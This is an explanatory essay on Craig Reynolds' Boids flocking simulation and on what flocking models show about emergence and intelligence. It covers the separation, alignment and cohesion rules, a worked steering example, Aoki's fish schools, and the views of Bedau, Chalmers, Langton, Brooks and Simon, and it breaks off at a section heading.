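# Boids and flocking simulations: what they show about collective behaviour and what they cannot show about intelligence

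## What a flocking simulation is, and what intelligence would require

A flocking simulation is a computer program in which many simulated animals each follow the same few rules and together move like a flock of birds or a school of fish. Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics programmer, published the best-known one, Boids, in 1987. Animators use such programs to create crowd scenes, physicists to study how order arises among moving particles, biologists to test ideas about real animals, and engineers to steer groups of robots.

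Each simulated animal is an agent, which here means anything that senses its surroundings and chooses its own next action. It follows local rules, which use only information the agent can sense nearby.

The program runs as a loop. For every agent it finds the neighbours, usually all the agents within a set distance or a set number of the nearest ones. From their positions and velocities it computes a turn. (In Boids the turn comes from three rules: keep clear of neighbours, match their velocity, stay close to them.) Then it moves every agent a short step and starts again. If agent $i$ has position $x_i$ and velocity $v_i$, one pass through the loop is

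$$v_i(t+1) = v_i(t) + a_i(t), \qquad x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + v_i(t+1).$$

Only the steering term $a_i$ makes the agents flock, and it depends on agent $i$ and what that agent senses around it. The program contains no route for the flock and no variable for where it is going. Researchers compute measures of the whole flock afterwards. A common one is polarisation, the length of the average heading vector, which ranges from near 0 when the headings are random to 1 when all the agents point the same way.

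People who watch a simulated flock tend to see a purpose in it. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, was most puzzled by the "strong impression of intentional, centralized control" that natural flocks give, since all the evidence pointed to each animal acting on what it perceived locally. When a simulated flock parts around a pillar and closes up behind it, a viewer will readily call that a decision. Reynolds himself joked that the boids seemed "to have a mind of their own" when deadlines were approaching and the flocks were going the wrong way.

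Some of a flock's apparent intelligence comes from the viewer. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that people can often predict what others will do quite well using folk psychology, the everyday habit of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. Similarly, a viewer who supposes that a simulated flock wants to stay together and dislikes pillars will guess its next move fairly well, but this doesn't settle whether anything in the program wants anything.

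### Weak and strong emergence

The usual word for what the viewer sees is emergence, a pattern of the whole that arises from the interaction of the parts, although no part has an instruction to make it. Philosophers use the word in a weak and a strong sense, and much confusion about flocks comes from mixing up the two.

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave the standard account of the weak sense of emergence in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He starts from a system of small parts and a "microdynamic", the rule for how the parts' states change from one moment to the next. A macrostate, such as polarisation, is a property of the whole that consists entirely of the states of the parts. Bedau calls a macrostate weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulation. To learn whether it holds at step 10,000, one has to work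 through the 9,999 steps before.

Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. The future of some patterns is obvious without running them. For example, a square block of four living cells will never change. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino spreads outward and throws off fragments, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run it. When run, it settles down after 1,103 steps.

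Flocks, too, can be easy or hard to predict. Two agents too far apart to sense each other, with nothing else around, fly straight on, so we can predict their positions without a computer. When three hundred agents fly close together, each turn changes which agents are neighbours, and that affects the next turn.

Bedau concedes that researchers can seldom prove that no shortcut exists, and treats most claims of weak emergence as empirical claims supported by evidence. The definition depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people know, so even an infinitely fast calculator would have to go through the steps. If somebody finds a formula that skips the steps, the macrostate was never weakly emergent.

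The philosopher Nora Berenstain thinks this condition is too easy to meet. A swarm with unpredictably jumbled headings might satisfy it just as well as a flock in formation. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, she therefore adds that the macrostate must be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full listing captures it. For Krakauer and colleagues, too, the minimum sign of emergence is a shorter, coarser description that still predicts what the system will do. A flock in formation is a good candidate because its position, heading and rough shape may stand in for hundreds of separate trajectories.

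The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. In a 2006 chapter, *Strong and weak emergence*, he holds that consciousness is the only clear case, because a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Strong emergence of this kind would require new fundamental laws of nature. Bedau considered a version in which the whole has an irreducible causal power over its own parts. He found it "uncomfortably like magic" and could find no thriving research programme that used it.

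A deterministic program can show only weak emergence. The computer calculates each state of the flock from the one before, so the rules and the starting positions fix every later position. They also fix anything that consists of positions and headings, such as a turn, a split or a polarisation of 0.95. Given enough time, a person could deduce all of it by hand. The same is true when the rules include random noise, because Bedau counts each chance event among the external conditions from which the flock's behaviour is deduced. The argument covers only what the flock does. Whether experience could accompany the running of a program is a separate question, which watching the simulation cannot settle.

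Chalmers uses "weak" a little differently from Bedau, whose definition does not depend on the observer's experience. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level rules, which makes emergence partly a matter of psychology. A flock on a screen could then have been emergent to an audience in 1987 and be much less so to a student who has written three such programs.

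### Four accounts of intelligence

Bedau includes tornadoes among his examples of apparent emergence, and nobody thinks they are intelligent, so apparent emergence is not enough to make a flock intelligent. What else is required depends on what intelligence is. There is no agreed definition, but four accounts cover most of what people mean when they argue about flocks.

The broadest comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn this into a single number for an agent $\pi$:

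$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The sum runs over every computable environment $\mu$. $V$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, regardless of how it does so. $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. An agent that does very well in one environment and fails in all the others scores little more than that one term.

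Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the number is computable only in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the formula's weighting, which relies on Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. To score a flock, one must first name a goal and say whether the score belongs to one agent or to the group. *Adaptivity* (2023) chooses the group and defines swarm intelligence as the emergent ability of a decentralised system to adjust its collective behaviour to meet changing goals in changing surroundings.

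In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He treats skill as the output of this process and thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because a designer can use unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice to give a system high skill at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises. Applying this definition to a flock means looking at what the agents had at the start of the run, including every rule the programmer typed in, and what they picked up afterwards.

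According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), these two approaches carry opposite risks. Accounts based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. Chollet's is tied in practice to one family of abstract puzzles, so it may be too narrow and measure skill at those puzzles rather than intelligence.

Neither account was written with groups in mind, but the biologists Krause, Ruxton and Krause proposed one that was. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* (O'Bryan, Beier and Salas, 2020) quotes their 2010 definition of swarm intelligence, in which group living helps in "solving cognitive problems that go beyond the capacity of single animals". The animals must do this by combining their information or behaviour through social interaction. Suppose each fish in a school has only a rough idea of the direction of a target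 and also tries to stay with the others. The school then moves in roughly the average direction, and the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and not biased to one side, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of fish, so twenty-five fish that are each about 20 degrees off would together be about 4 degrees off.

Averaging of this sort requires no learning, so a school could meet Krause, Ruxton and Krause's definition and gain nothing on Chollet's scale. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, also argues that crediting a group with solving a problem requires only that several agents brought the solution about. The group need not be a further agent, even if no member could have managed alone. For example, "The neighbours moved the piano" can be true without there being any mover besides the neighbours.

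The fourth account separates emergent capability from emergent intelligence. In a paper about large language models, which are systems trained to predict and produce text, Krakauer and colleagues start with the example of a pocket calculator. They consider it very capable but not intelligent, because it cannot draw analogies between its functions or modify them to make new ones. In their sense, a capability is emergent when a system performs a task by means of new, coarser internal structure that nobody engineered piece by piece. Intelligence is the use of such compact structure to solve a broad range of problems quickly and with little effort, and to carry an idea from one field into another, as physicists did when they used the inverse square law for gravity, light and sound. They call this doing "more with less", as opposed to the "more with more" of a system that needs a new mechanism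 for every new task.

Not everyone accepts that parsimony is the mark of intelligence. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), a reply to Krakauer and colleagues, describes general intelligence in its subtitle as an "archipelago of experts". The dispute bears on flocks because three short rules produce many kinds of group motion, which looks parsimonious. We then have to ask whether that parsimony belongs to the flock or to the person who found the rules.

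### Agent, interaction and designer

A success can come from the individual agent, the interaction between agents, or the designer who chose the rules and the goal, and it usually comes from a mixture of these.

When a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through a winter night, part of the success is due to the device, which senses the temperature and switches the boiler. If the sensor breaks, the room goes cold. Interaction between agents contributes nothing, because no other thermostat is involved. The rest is due to people, the engineer who arranged for a low reading to turn the heat on and the householder who chose 20 degrees.

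When two hundred simulated birds pass a pillar without a collision, the individual birds, their interaction and the programmer all contribute to the result. Each bird steers away when it senses the pillar. Birds at the back, too far away to sense it, turn because the birds in front of them have turned. The programmer set the sensing distance and the strength of each rule, discarded the settings that ended in crashes, and chose getting past the pillar as the measure of success.

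An experimenter can test separately how much interaction and tuning contribute. One test of interaction is to send a single bird at the pillar. If it does as well as the two hundred, interaction added nothing to the avoidance. Another is to fly all two hundred with their sensing of one another switched off. To test the tuning, the experimenter can move the pillar or change the task without retuning. If performance then collapses, much of the original success came from the tuning.

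*Swarm intelligence in fish?* (Ioannou, 2016) explains that this is much harder with live animals. Larger groups often do better at tasks such as finding food or spotting predators, but this can happen in several ways. Each animal may think better in company because it feels safer and has attention to spare. One member may know the answer and lead. Someone may collect everyone's information centrally, as the statistician Francis Galton did with a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox. Or the animals may exchange information through repeated, unsupervised local interactions, and Ioannou uses the term swarm intelligence only for gains made this way. These mechanisms can also combine, as when ants look for a new nest: scouts settle on a site through interactions among themselves, then lead the rest of the colony there.

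The designer's contribution is the easiest to overlook because the designer finishes before the simulation starts. Reynolds openly acknowledged this contribution. He suggested calling the person who makes this sort of animation a "meta-animator", "less a designer of motion and more a designer of behavior", something like a theatre director whose instructions reach the audience only through the actors.

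Reynolds set out to produce a flock, so whether the result counts as emergent depends on the definition. Chalmers sketched several definitions as a graduate student in 1990, and two of them give different answers. The first defines emergence as complex and interesting behaviour that results from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways, and a simulated flock qualifies. The second counts only interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals, which excludes the flocking itself and leaves only behaviour Reynolds did not aim for. Krakauer and colleagues similarly observe that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because these systems are built to produce the target behaviour.

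Krakauer and colleagues list flocking among the cases of emergence in which evolution or learning has already built knowledge of a complicated environment into the local rules. Over many generations, predators and food supplies shaped how a starling responds to its neighbours. In Boids, by contrast, one programmer wrote the rules and then, by his own account, spent a lot of time trying to get the flocks to move as he intended.

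## How Boids works (1982 to 1987)

Five years before Boids, the fisheries scientist Ichiro Aoki (1982), in *A Simulation Study on the Schooling Mechanism in Fish*, produced group movement from rules much like Reynolds'. Aoki wanted to know what each fish has to do for a school to hold together. His simulated fish moved away from neighbours that were too close, swam parallel to others and approached those farther off. At every step the program picked each fish's speed and direction at random, but the position and heading of its neighbours made some directions more likely than others. According to Sar, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay of sync and swarm*, each fish had a limited angle of view and took a weighted average of the directions of the neighbours within it. The schools typically had eight fish and never more than thirty-two.

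These schools moved as a unit, although no fish had information about the whole school and none led consistently. The pattern of movement varied widely when Aoki changed the settings. He concluded that fish need two behaviours to school effectively: approach, which brings them together, and parallel orientation, which lets the group travel.

One working simulation is enough to show that a group can move together without a leader, and the biologist Iain Couzin (2002) credits Aoki and Reynolds, among others, with showing this. Aoki's claim about what fish must have to form a school is harder to support with a simulation, because some rule he didn't try might also produce one. *Positional choice and robust collective behavior in fish schools* (2026) describes a major family of models, derived from Aoki's scheme, that divides the space around each fish into zones of avoidance, parallel movement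 and attraction.

Aoki's paper is not among the 41 works that Reynolds cites, so Reynolds probably reached his rules independently. He also wanted to animate flocks rather than explain how fish school, which was Aoki's aim.

### The animator's problem

Computer animators in the 1980s commonly set a character's position at certain frames and let the computer fill in the frames between. Reynolds thought that doing this for every bird in a flock would be tedious and would almost certainly produce mistakes. At 30 frames per second, a ten-second shot has 300 frames, and in each one the animator of an eighty-bird flock would have to keep all 3,160 pairs of birds apart. If the director wanted the flock to turn earlier, the animator would have to redo all eighty paths.

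Susan Amkraut, Michael Girard and George Karl had already avoided this kind of scripting in a 1985 film from Ohio State University. They filled the scene with force fields that accelerated each bird according to its position, and put a field of repulsion around every bird and solid object. The birds flew out of a minaret, passed between columns and spiralled down into a courtyard without colliding.

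Reynolds started from particle systems, a technique for drawing fire, smoke and clouds as large collections of moving dots. He replaced each dot with a boid, a body with a front and a top, and made the boids react to one another. He guessed that a boid's behaviour was ten to a hundred times as complex as a typical particle's, but far less complex than a real bird's.

At each step a boid moves a short way forward along its own axis and turns to a new heading. The program caps its speed and limits its acceleration to a set fraction of the maximum speed. If the limit is a tenth of full speed per frame, a boid needs at least twenty frames to go from full speed in one direction to full speed in the opposite direction. Its motion therefore stays smooth even when its steering instructions change abruptly. Reynolds described the acceleration limit as a simple model of a creature with a finite amount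 of energy. He used gravity only to make the boids bank when they turn, as aircraft do. Banking makes the flight look right, and he could reverse it for a cartoon effect.

### Three rules in order of precedence

These bodies can fly but have no reason to stay together. Reynolds gave them three rules, and the order matters:

1. Collision avoidance: steer away from nearby flockmates before hitting them.
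2. Velocity matching: fly at the same speed and in the same direction as nearby flockmates.
3. Flock centering: stay close to nearby flockmates.

A history of computer graphics from Ohio State University gives the rules the names that have since become usual: separation, alignment and cohesion.

Separation depends only on the neighbours' positions, and alignment only on their velocities. Separation sets a minimum gap between boids, and alignment tends to preserve it, because boids with the same velocity stay the same distance apart and are unlikely to collide soon. Reynolds therefore called velocity matching a predictive version of collision avoidance.

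Cohesion steers a boid towards the average position of its nearby flockmates. Deep inside a flock, a boid has neighbours on every side, so their average position is close to its own and the pull is weak. At the edge, all the neighbours are on one side, so the pull is stronger and bends the boid's path inwards. The flock keeps an edge although no boid has information about the flock's overall shape.

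### What a boid can sense

The computer stores the exact position, heading and velocity of every object in the scene, so a boid could react to all of them. Reynolds withheld most of this information from each boid because he had seen how an earlier version behaved without a limit.

In that version, which he called a central force model, each boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock. When the flock was widely scattered, all its members converged on that point at the same time. For example, if two groups of fifty boids fly side by side, a hundred body lengths apart, the centre of all hundred lies in the empty air between them, and both groups rush towards it. If each boid instead senses only flockmates within ten body lengths, it steers towards a centre inside its own group, and the two groups continue side by side.

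Real flocks sometimes split to go round an obstacle, but a central force prevents this by pulling both halves back towards the middle. Under the local rule, a boid stays close only to its neighbours, so it is not pulled towards the half that went the other way. *Collective motion* (2010), a review of the field, and Sar and colleagues both summarise the third rule as staying close to the centre of mass of the flock, which, taken literally, is the version Reynolds abandoned.

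The neighbourhood in the final model is a sphere around the boid, with two settings, a radius and an exponent. The radius fixes how far the boid can sense, and the exponent fixes how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. Reynolds loosely calls the fading an "inverse exponential", but the rest of his account fits a power of the distance $d$:

$$w(d) = \frac{1}{d^{\,p}} \ \text{ for } d \le r, \qquad w(d) = 0 \ \text{ for } d > r.$$

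With $p = 2$, a flockmate one body length away counts nine times as much as one three lengths away. Boids uses a metric neighbourhood, which includes every agent within a fixed distance. *Collective motion* reports measurements suggesting that starlings instead respond to their six or seven nearest neighbours, however far away they are.

Reynolds arrived at the inverse square by trial and error. At first he made attraction and repulsion grow in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring, and the flock bounced because a boid far from its neighbours would accelerate hard towards them and overshoot. He considered this fine for a cartoon but not very realistic. Inverse-square weights reduced the bouncing and made the flock look more natural. They also agreed with the work of Brian Partridge, who had measured how schooling fish position themselves and found that a neighbour's influence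 falls with the square or the cube of its distance. The area that a fish takes up in another's view shrinks with the square of the distance, and the pressure waves that fish sense through the lateral line, an organ along their sides, weaken with the cube.

Reynolds concluded that the motion people recognise as flocking "depends upon a limited, localized view of the world". He based this on comparing, by eye, boids that steer for the centre of the whole flock with boids that steer for the centre of their neighbours. The comparison is strong evidence against that one use of global information, but it doesn't show that every far-sighted boid would flock badly. Reynolds supposed that long-range vision helps real flocks of birds find each other. A boid's short range of perception is closer to that of fish in murky water, or cattle that cannot see past the rest of the herd, so he thought Boids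 was a better model of a school or a herd than of a flock.

The spherical neighbourhood also had a fault. Boids at the front of a flock reacted to the crowd behind them and tended to get distracted, as Reynolds put it. He expected a neighbourhood stretched forwards to help, and was working on one when the paper came out.

### Combining the requests

Each rule produces an acceleration request, an arrow giving the direction and size of a change in velocity. The program cuts any request longer than 1 down to length 1, and the animator can weaken each rule further with a strength setting between 0 and 1. Since the requests often conflict, the program must combine them into a single steering term.

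Reynolds first tried a weighted average of the accelerations produced by the rules, which worked "pretty well" in ordinary flight. In an emergency it could fail badly, because opposite accelerations cancel. If one rule produces a hard left turn in front of a wall and another produces a hard right, the average is almost zero and the boid flies into the wall. The average can also point in a bad direction when nothing cancels. In a grid of city streets, north and east may both be clear while northeast leads into a skyscraper.

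He replaced the average with what he called prioritized acceleration allocation. The program adds up the requests in order of priority and keeps a separate total of their lengths. When that total passes the boid's maximum acceleration, the program trims the last request to fit and drops the rest. An urgent swerve can therefore use up the whole allowance, leaving none for cohesion until the danger is over.

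The difference shows up even with three boids in two dimensions. Boid A is at (0, 0), flying right with velocity (1, 0). B is two body lengths ahead at (2, 0), crossing A's path with velocity (0, 1). C is one body length to A's left at (0, 1), with velocity (1, 1). All three are within sensing range, and every strength is set to 1.

The common modern form of separation divides the offset from each neighbour by the squared distance. B is two lengths away and contributes (−2, 0)/4 = (−0.5, 0). C is one length away and contributes (0, −1)/1 = (0, −1). Their sum is (−0.5, −1).

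For alignment, the neighbours' average velocity is (0.5, 1), and subtracting A's velocity gives a request of (−0.5, 1). For cohesion, the neighbours' average position is (1, 0.5), which is also the request because A is at the origin. All three arrows are about 1.12 long, so the program shortens each to length 1.

| Rule | Request | Cut to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | (−0.5, −1) | (−0.45, −0.89) |
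| Alignment | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.45, 0.89) |
| Cohesion | (1, 0.5) | (0.89, 0.45) |

The average of the three is about (0, 0.15). Adding it to A's velocity gives (1, 0.15), a slight left turn of between 8 and 9 degrees that takes A towards C, its nearest neighbour. The upward pull of alignment has cancelled the downward push of separation, and the small remainder comes from cohesion, which Reynolds ranked lowest of the three.

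Under priority allocation with a maximum acceleration of 1, separation comes first and uses all of the available acceleration. The steering term is (−0.45, −0.89) and A's new velocity is (0.55, −0.89), so A turns 58 degrees to the right, away from C. If B and C held their courses for one step, the distance between A and B would shrink from 2 to 1.3 under averaging and grow to 2.4 under priority allocation.

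A maximum acceleration as large as the boid's speed is generous, but a smaller one would only spread the turn over several frames, not change its direction. With inverse-square weights for separation, A still turns about 7 degrees towards C under averaging and 52 degrees away under priority allocation. Two programs with the same three rules can therefore turn the same boid in opposite directions, depending on how they combine them.

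Under priority allocation, lower-priority rules can still affect the result. If C moves out to (0, 3), the separation request shrinks to a length of 0.6. Alignment then gets the remaining 0.4, and cohesion still gets nothing.

Many later versions of Boids leave the priorities out. *New Trends in Kinetic Theory Towards the Complexity of Living Systems* (2025) describes Reynolds' method as a weighted sum of the three rules, which is close to the one he gave up. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) also builds its simulated swarm on a weighted sum:

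$$v_i(t+1) = v_i(t) + w_s S_i + w_a A_i + w_c C_i + w_r R_i.$$

$S$, $A$ and $C$ are separation, alignment and cohesion, $R$ is repulsion from a helper agent, and each $w$ is a weight that the programmer chooses. With suitable weights this can work well. In the example, boid A turns away from boid C once separation is weighted more than 1.5 times as heavily as each of the other two rules. At exactly 1.5 times, boid A slows down but flies straight on. But the right weights depend on where the neighbours are, and Reynolds found the balance "precarious" and hard to adjust.

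Some biologists' models have kept a form of priority. *Positional choice and robust collective behavior in fish schools* describes one in which repulsion comes first, and the program averages alignment and attraction only when no neighbour is too close.

### From the first frame to a steady flock

Reynolds usually started a run with random positions and velocities. If the boids began too close together, the flock burst outwards in what he called a "flash expansion". If they began farther apart, they gathered into small flocks, which might then join up. The members of a flock soon headed in roughly the same direction at roughly the same speed, and they turned together.

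Boids is deterministic apart from its random start, and the program could repeat a run exactly by reusing the same random numbers. When a boid does something surprising, the cause must therefore lie in the starting positions, the rules or the scene. Aoki's simulated fish, by contrast, moved partly at random throughout.

### Obstacles and destinations

To help boids avoid obstacles, Reynolds gave the program both force fields, like those in the Ohio State film, and a technique he called steer-to-avoid. Force fields worked in undemanding scenes. But when a boid flies straight at an obstacle, the field pushes it straight back along its path, so the boid slows down without turning. A force field also pushes at a boid flying safely alongside a wall. It tends to be too weak at a distance, where a small correction would be enough, and too strong close up.

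Steer-to-avoid responds only to obstacles directly ahead. He considered it more robust and closer to how a real bird uses its eyes. The program extends a line forward from the boid and checks whether it hits an obstacle. If it does, the program takes the obstacle's outline as seen from the boid, finds the edge nearest the point of impact, and steers the boid toward a point one body length beyond that edge. Suppose a pillar is six body lengths wide and the boid is on course to hit it one length left of centre. The left edge is two lengths from the point of impact and the right edge is four, so the boid aims three lengths to the left of that point.

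Steer-to-avoid also explains how a flock splits around a pillar without any rule for splitting. Boids heading for the left half of the pillar go left and those heading for the right half go right, while local cohesion keeps each boid near the neighbours that went the same way. If the two groups come back within sensing range of each other on the far side, cohesion can draw them together again.

So far the program has no information about where the flock should go. An animator may need the flock to enter from the left at one moment and leave the frame at another, so Reynolds added what he called a migratory urge. The animator sets one direction or target point for the whole flock, and the program gradually turns each boid towards it. The animator can lead the flock through the scene by moving the target along a path a little ahead of the boids. Even if the target jumps, the boids' momentum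 keeps their flight smooth.

The target is not local information. It comes from the animator's script and reaches boids that could never have sensed it for themselves. When a flock in a film flies under a bridge on cue, the animator deserves the credit for the route and the timing. The boids and their interaction produce the spacing, the small adjustments and any splitting on the way. (Engineers later found that large groups following rules of this kind tend to break into fragments unless they share a goal.)

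### The cost of finding neighbours

Limiting what a boid could sense did not at first save computing time, because the program checked every boid against every other to find those nearby. The work grew with the square of the flock's size, so 80 boids required 6,400 comparisons. On the Symbolics 3600 workstation Reynolds used, each frame took about 95 seconds and a ten-second test took about eight hours. A flock of 160 would have needed four times as many comparisons and, if the time grew at the same rate, well over a day.

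Real schools of fish show no sign of having a maximum size. Herring migrate in schools up to seventeen miles long that contain millions of fish. Reynolds inferred that the effort each animal makes must be largely independent of the size of the group. He suggested that a program could come closer to this by sorting the boids into bins by position, so that each boid had to check only the bins nearby.

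Reynolds's *Interaction with Groups of Autonomous Characters* (2000) described a working version that divided space into a lattice of boxes. Because boids keep a minimum distance from one another, at most some number $k$ can fit inside any neighbourhood, so the work grows as $N \times k$ instead of $N^2$. In a test with 1,000 birds, finding neighbours this way was about sixteen times faster. Reynolds used the method in a PlayStation 2 demonstration in which a player drives a toy car at 280 pigeons in a park and they flee in real time. To save more time, he updated each pigeon's steering only ten times a second, while the screen updated sixty times.

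Programmers still use the same idea in much larger simulations. *TeraAgent* (2025), an engine for general agent-based simulation, uses a grid to find neighbours among as many as half a trillion agents.

### What Reynolds conceded

In the paper, Reynolds wrote that the success and validity of his simulations were "difficult to measure objectively". He said they seemed to agree with certain criteria and statistics that zoologists had published, but he gave no figures to show how closely. He put more weight on the fact that many people who saw the animations recognised a flock at once, even though the boids were rigid shapes rather like paper aeroplanes.

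Recognition by an audience is the right test for an animator, but it is a weak test of how birds flock. The birds in the Ohio State film followed force fields, a method Reynolds called completely unlike his own, yet he thought the film had produced good results. If two different mechanisms can both look convincing, a biologist cannot tell from appearance alone which of them birds use.

Boids also left at least one behaviour of real flocks unexplained. A turn can spread through a flock of birds about three times as fast as it would if each bird merely reacted to a startled neighbour. The biologist Wayne Potts proposed that birds see the wave of turning approach and time their own turn to meet it, as dancers in a chorus line do. A boid doesn't anticipate in this way, because it responds only to where its neighbours are and how they are moving now.

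A simulated flock left alone soon settles down. Separation and cohesion balance, the headings agree, and the motion "becomes rather sterile". According to Reynolds, the most interesting motion came from obstacles. In a film, the animator also chooses the surroundings, but Reynolds suggested that much of the complexity of real flocks might likewise come from the complexity of their surroundings.

Reynolds admitted that simple mazelike shapes would also confuse a boid, although an animal that could see would solve them easily. Boids do not see the scene or plan a path through it. They steer past the nearest edge, so they have no way to back out of a dead end and take a longer route. They also lack what he called a significant mental state. They don't get hungry, fear predators or need sleep, and he expected more interesting models to include such things.

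Reynolds wrote and debugged the first version and made seven short test films in the ten days before a conference in 1986. Controlling the flocks was his hardest practical problem and went on to take up a lot of his time. Changing a strength or a radius altered how every boid responded to its neighbours, and to see the effect on the flock he had to run the simulation again, which took about eight hours for ten seconds of film.

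## Flocks are taken as a model of intelligence (1987 to 1999)

A few months after Reynolds published Boids, the computer scientist Christopher Langton held a workshop on artificial life, a new field that studied living things by building systems that behave like them. Reynolds recalls on his Boids web page that a go-between contacted Langton, who let him give an informal presentation at the workshop. Boids became one of the field's standard examples. Evans reports in *The Hidden Bird Algorithm* that biologists also began to call Reynolds.

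In *Artificial Life*, Langton argued that artificial intelligence research had gone wrong from the start. Nobody knew how brains produce intelligence, so AI researchers used the technology they had, the serial computer program, in which one central procedure carries out one step at a time. Living things consist of millions of parts that act at once with none in charge, and Langton thought models of them should be built the same way. He also complained that AI had concentrated on producing intelligent solutions and neglected intelligent behaviour. Artificial life was to study the behaviour itself, whether or not it led to a solution.

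He concluded from simulations that "complex behavior need not have complex roots". A distributed system can also behave as if it had a central controller. If a flock can turn together without a leader, then perhaps an animal can act sensibly without a central reasoner, and researchers should look for simple, distributed causes before they assume complicated ones.

The first half of this argument is sound, but the second half is a guess about where to look. A simple program that produces one kind of complex behaviour doesn't show that other kinds have simple sources, and Langton himself wrote only of an "exciting possibility". He also saw why the search might be slow. Writing down rules and watching what they produce is easy, but working back from a behaviour to its rules, now called the inverse problem, is very hard. Langton connected this difficulty with Alan Turing's proof that no general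 procedure can tell, by inspecting a program, whether it will ever halt. He concluded that the only way to learn what some machines do is to run them. Anyone who wanted rules for intelligent behaviour would have to search by trial and error, as Reynolds had for flocking.

### Real flocking in a simulated flock

In a 1989 text quoted in *The logical Mechanisms of Life*, Langton set the demanding goal of tuning simple machines until their collective behaviour is "essentially the same" as some behaviour of a natural living system. By this standard, Boids are artificial birds that really flock. Reynolds took much the same view when he told Evans, "Whatever the hell they were, they were flocking."

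Langton went further about life and hoped for computer models that would "cease to be models of life and become examples of life themselves". In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, the philosopher Olson (1997) asks which thing in the computer would then be alive. Olson argues that it can't be a pattern of pure information, because such patterns never change, whereas organisms grow and die. A physical organism inside the machine would have to be made of bits of metal and silicon, which Olson finds strange but not obviously absurd.

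Whether boids actually flock is also open to question. When two boids draw together on the screen, the program changes some stored numbers and the viewer sees a picture of birds, but no two objects inside the computer move closer. Olson quotes a remark that computer-generated organisms are no more alive than "a virtual furnace is hot".

Intelligence may differ from heat in this respect. A simulated furnace produces no heat, but a program that simulates finding the shortest route between two towns really does find it. If intelligence consists in solving problems, then a simulated group that solves a problem could have real intelligence. Boids has no problem to solve, so the case for intelligence without a central planner rested on other systems, first robots and later a search method that began as a flock simulation.

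### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that a robot can act intelligently without a detailed internal model of the world or a plan worked out from it. He built each robot's control system in layers, each of which linked sensors to motors on its own. The bottom layer might keep the robot from hitting things, the second make it wander, and the third make it head for distant places. The layers ran at the same time, and fixed connections determined which one prevailed when they conflicted.

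The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, gives a fair, short account of why this might work. A robot can collect drink cans without a map of the room or a list of cans. The part that moves its hand takes over when the camera image stops moving and a streak of red appears. The robot selects each action using information from its surroundings, so it has little need to store a copy of them. As Kirsh puts it, "representation can be exchanged for control". Such a machine will appear to choose among goals, although no part of it compares them.

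Brooks supported his claim with an argument from evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that perceive and move well in a changing world, while human language, writing and expert knowledge appeared in the last small fraction of that time. He inferred that perceiving and moving are the hard part, and that reasoning must be fairly simple once they are in place. On this view, building a machine as competent as an insect would be a large step towards building a mind.

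Like these robots, Boids has no plan or map, and an urgent swerve overrides the milder rules much as one of Brooks's layers overrides another. But Brooks would have had a strong reason to reject it as evidence. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) made situatedness and embodiment central to his approach, meaning that a robot has to deal directly with the world around it, through a physical body. A boid gets the exact position and velocity of each neighbour from the program, so it never has to pick a bird out of a cluttered image or judge its distance. Brooks criticised mainstream AI researchers for assuming such tidy descriptions of the world and then solving problems stated in terms of them, as Boids does.

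### The ant on the beach

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, had already given a reason for caution about reading intelligence into complicated movement. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he described an ant making its way home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, because it turns aside for a pebble and works its way round a steep dune. Simon argued that the ant itself is simple and that the complexity of its path comes from the beach. On flat sand, the same ant would leave a nearly straight track.

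The complexity of the path taken by Simon's ant comes partly from the ant's surroundings. The same is true of Boids. Reynolds found that a flock soon settles into monotonous flight when there are no obstacles, so some of the complexity a viewer admires when a flock threads between pillars comes from the pillars. But Simon's ant is alone, whereas a boid reacts mostly to other boids, which react to it in turn, so some of the complexity of its path also comes from interaction.

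Brooks accepted Simon's story of the ant and wanted to extend it. He complained that Simon had not followed the idea through to human beings, much of whose activity might also reflect the world through simple mechanisms. Simon did apply the idea to people, but he counted the knowledge in a person's memory as part of the environment. His simple creature therefore searches a large store of symbols, unlike a robot that reacts to a red streak. The ant example shows that complicated behaviour is weak evidence of complicated machinery, but it doesn't show how much machinery a particular task requires.

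### Which tasks need concepts

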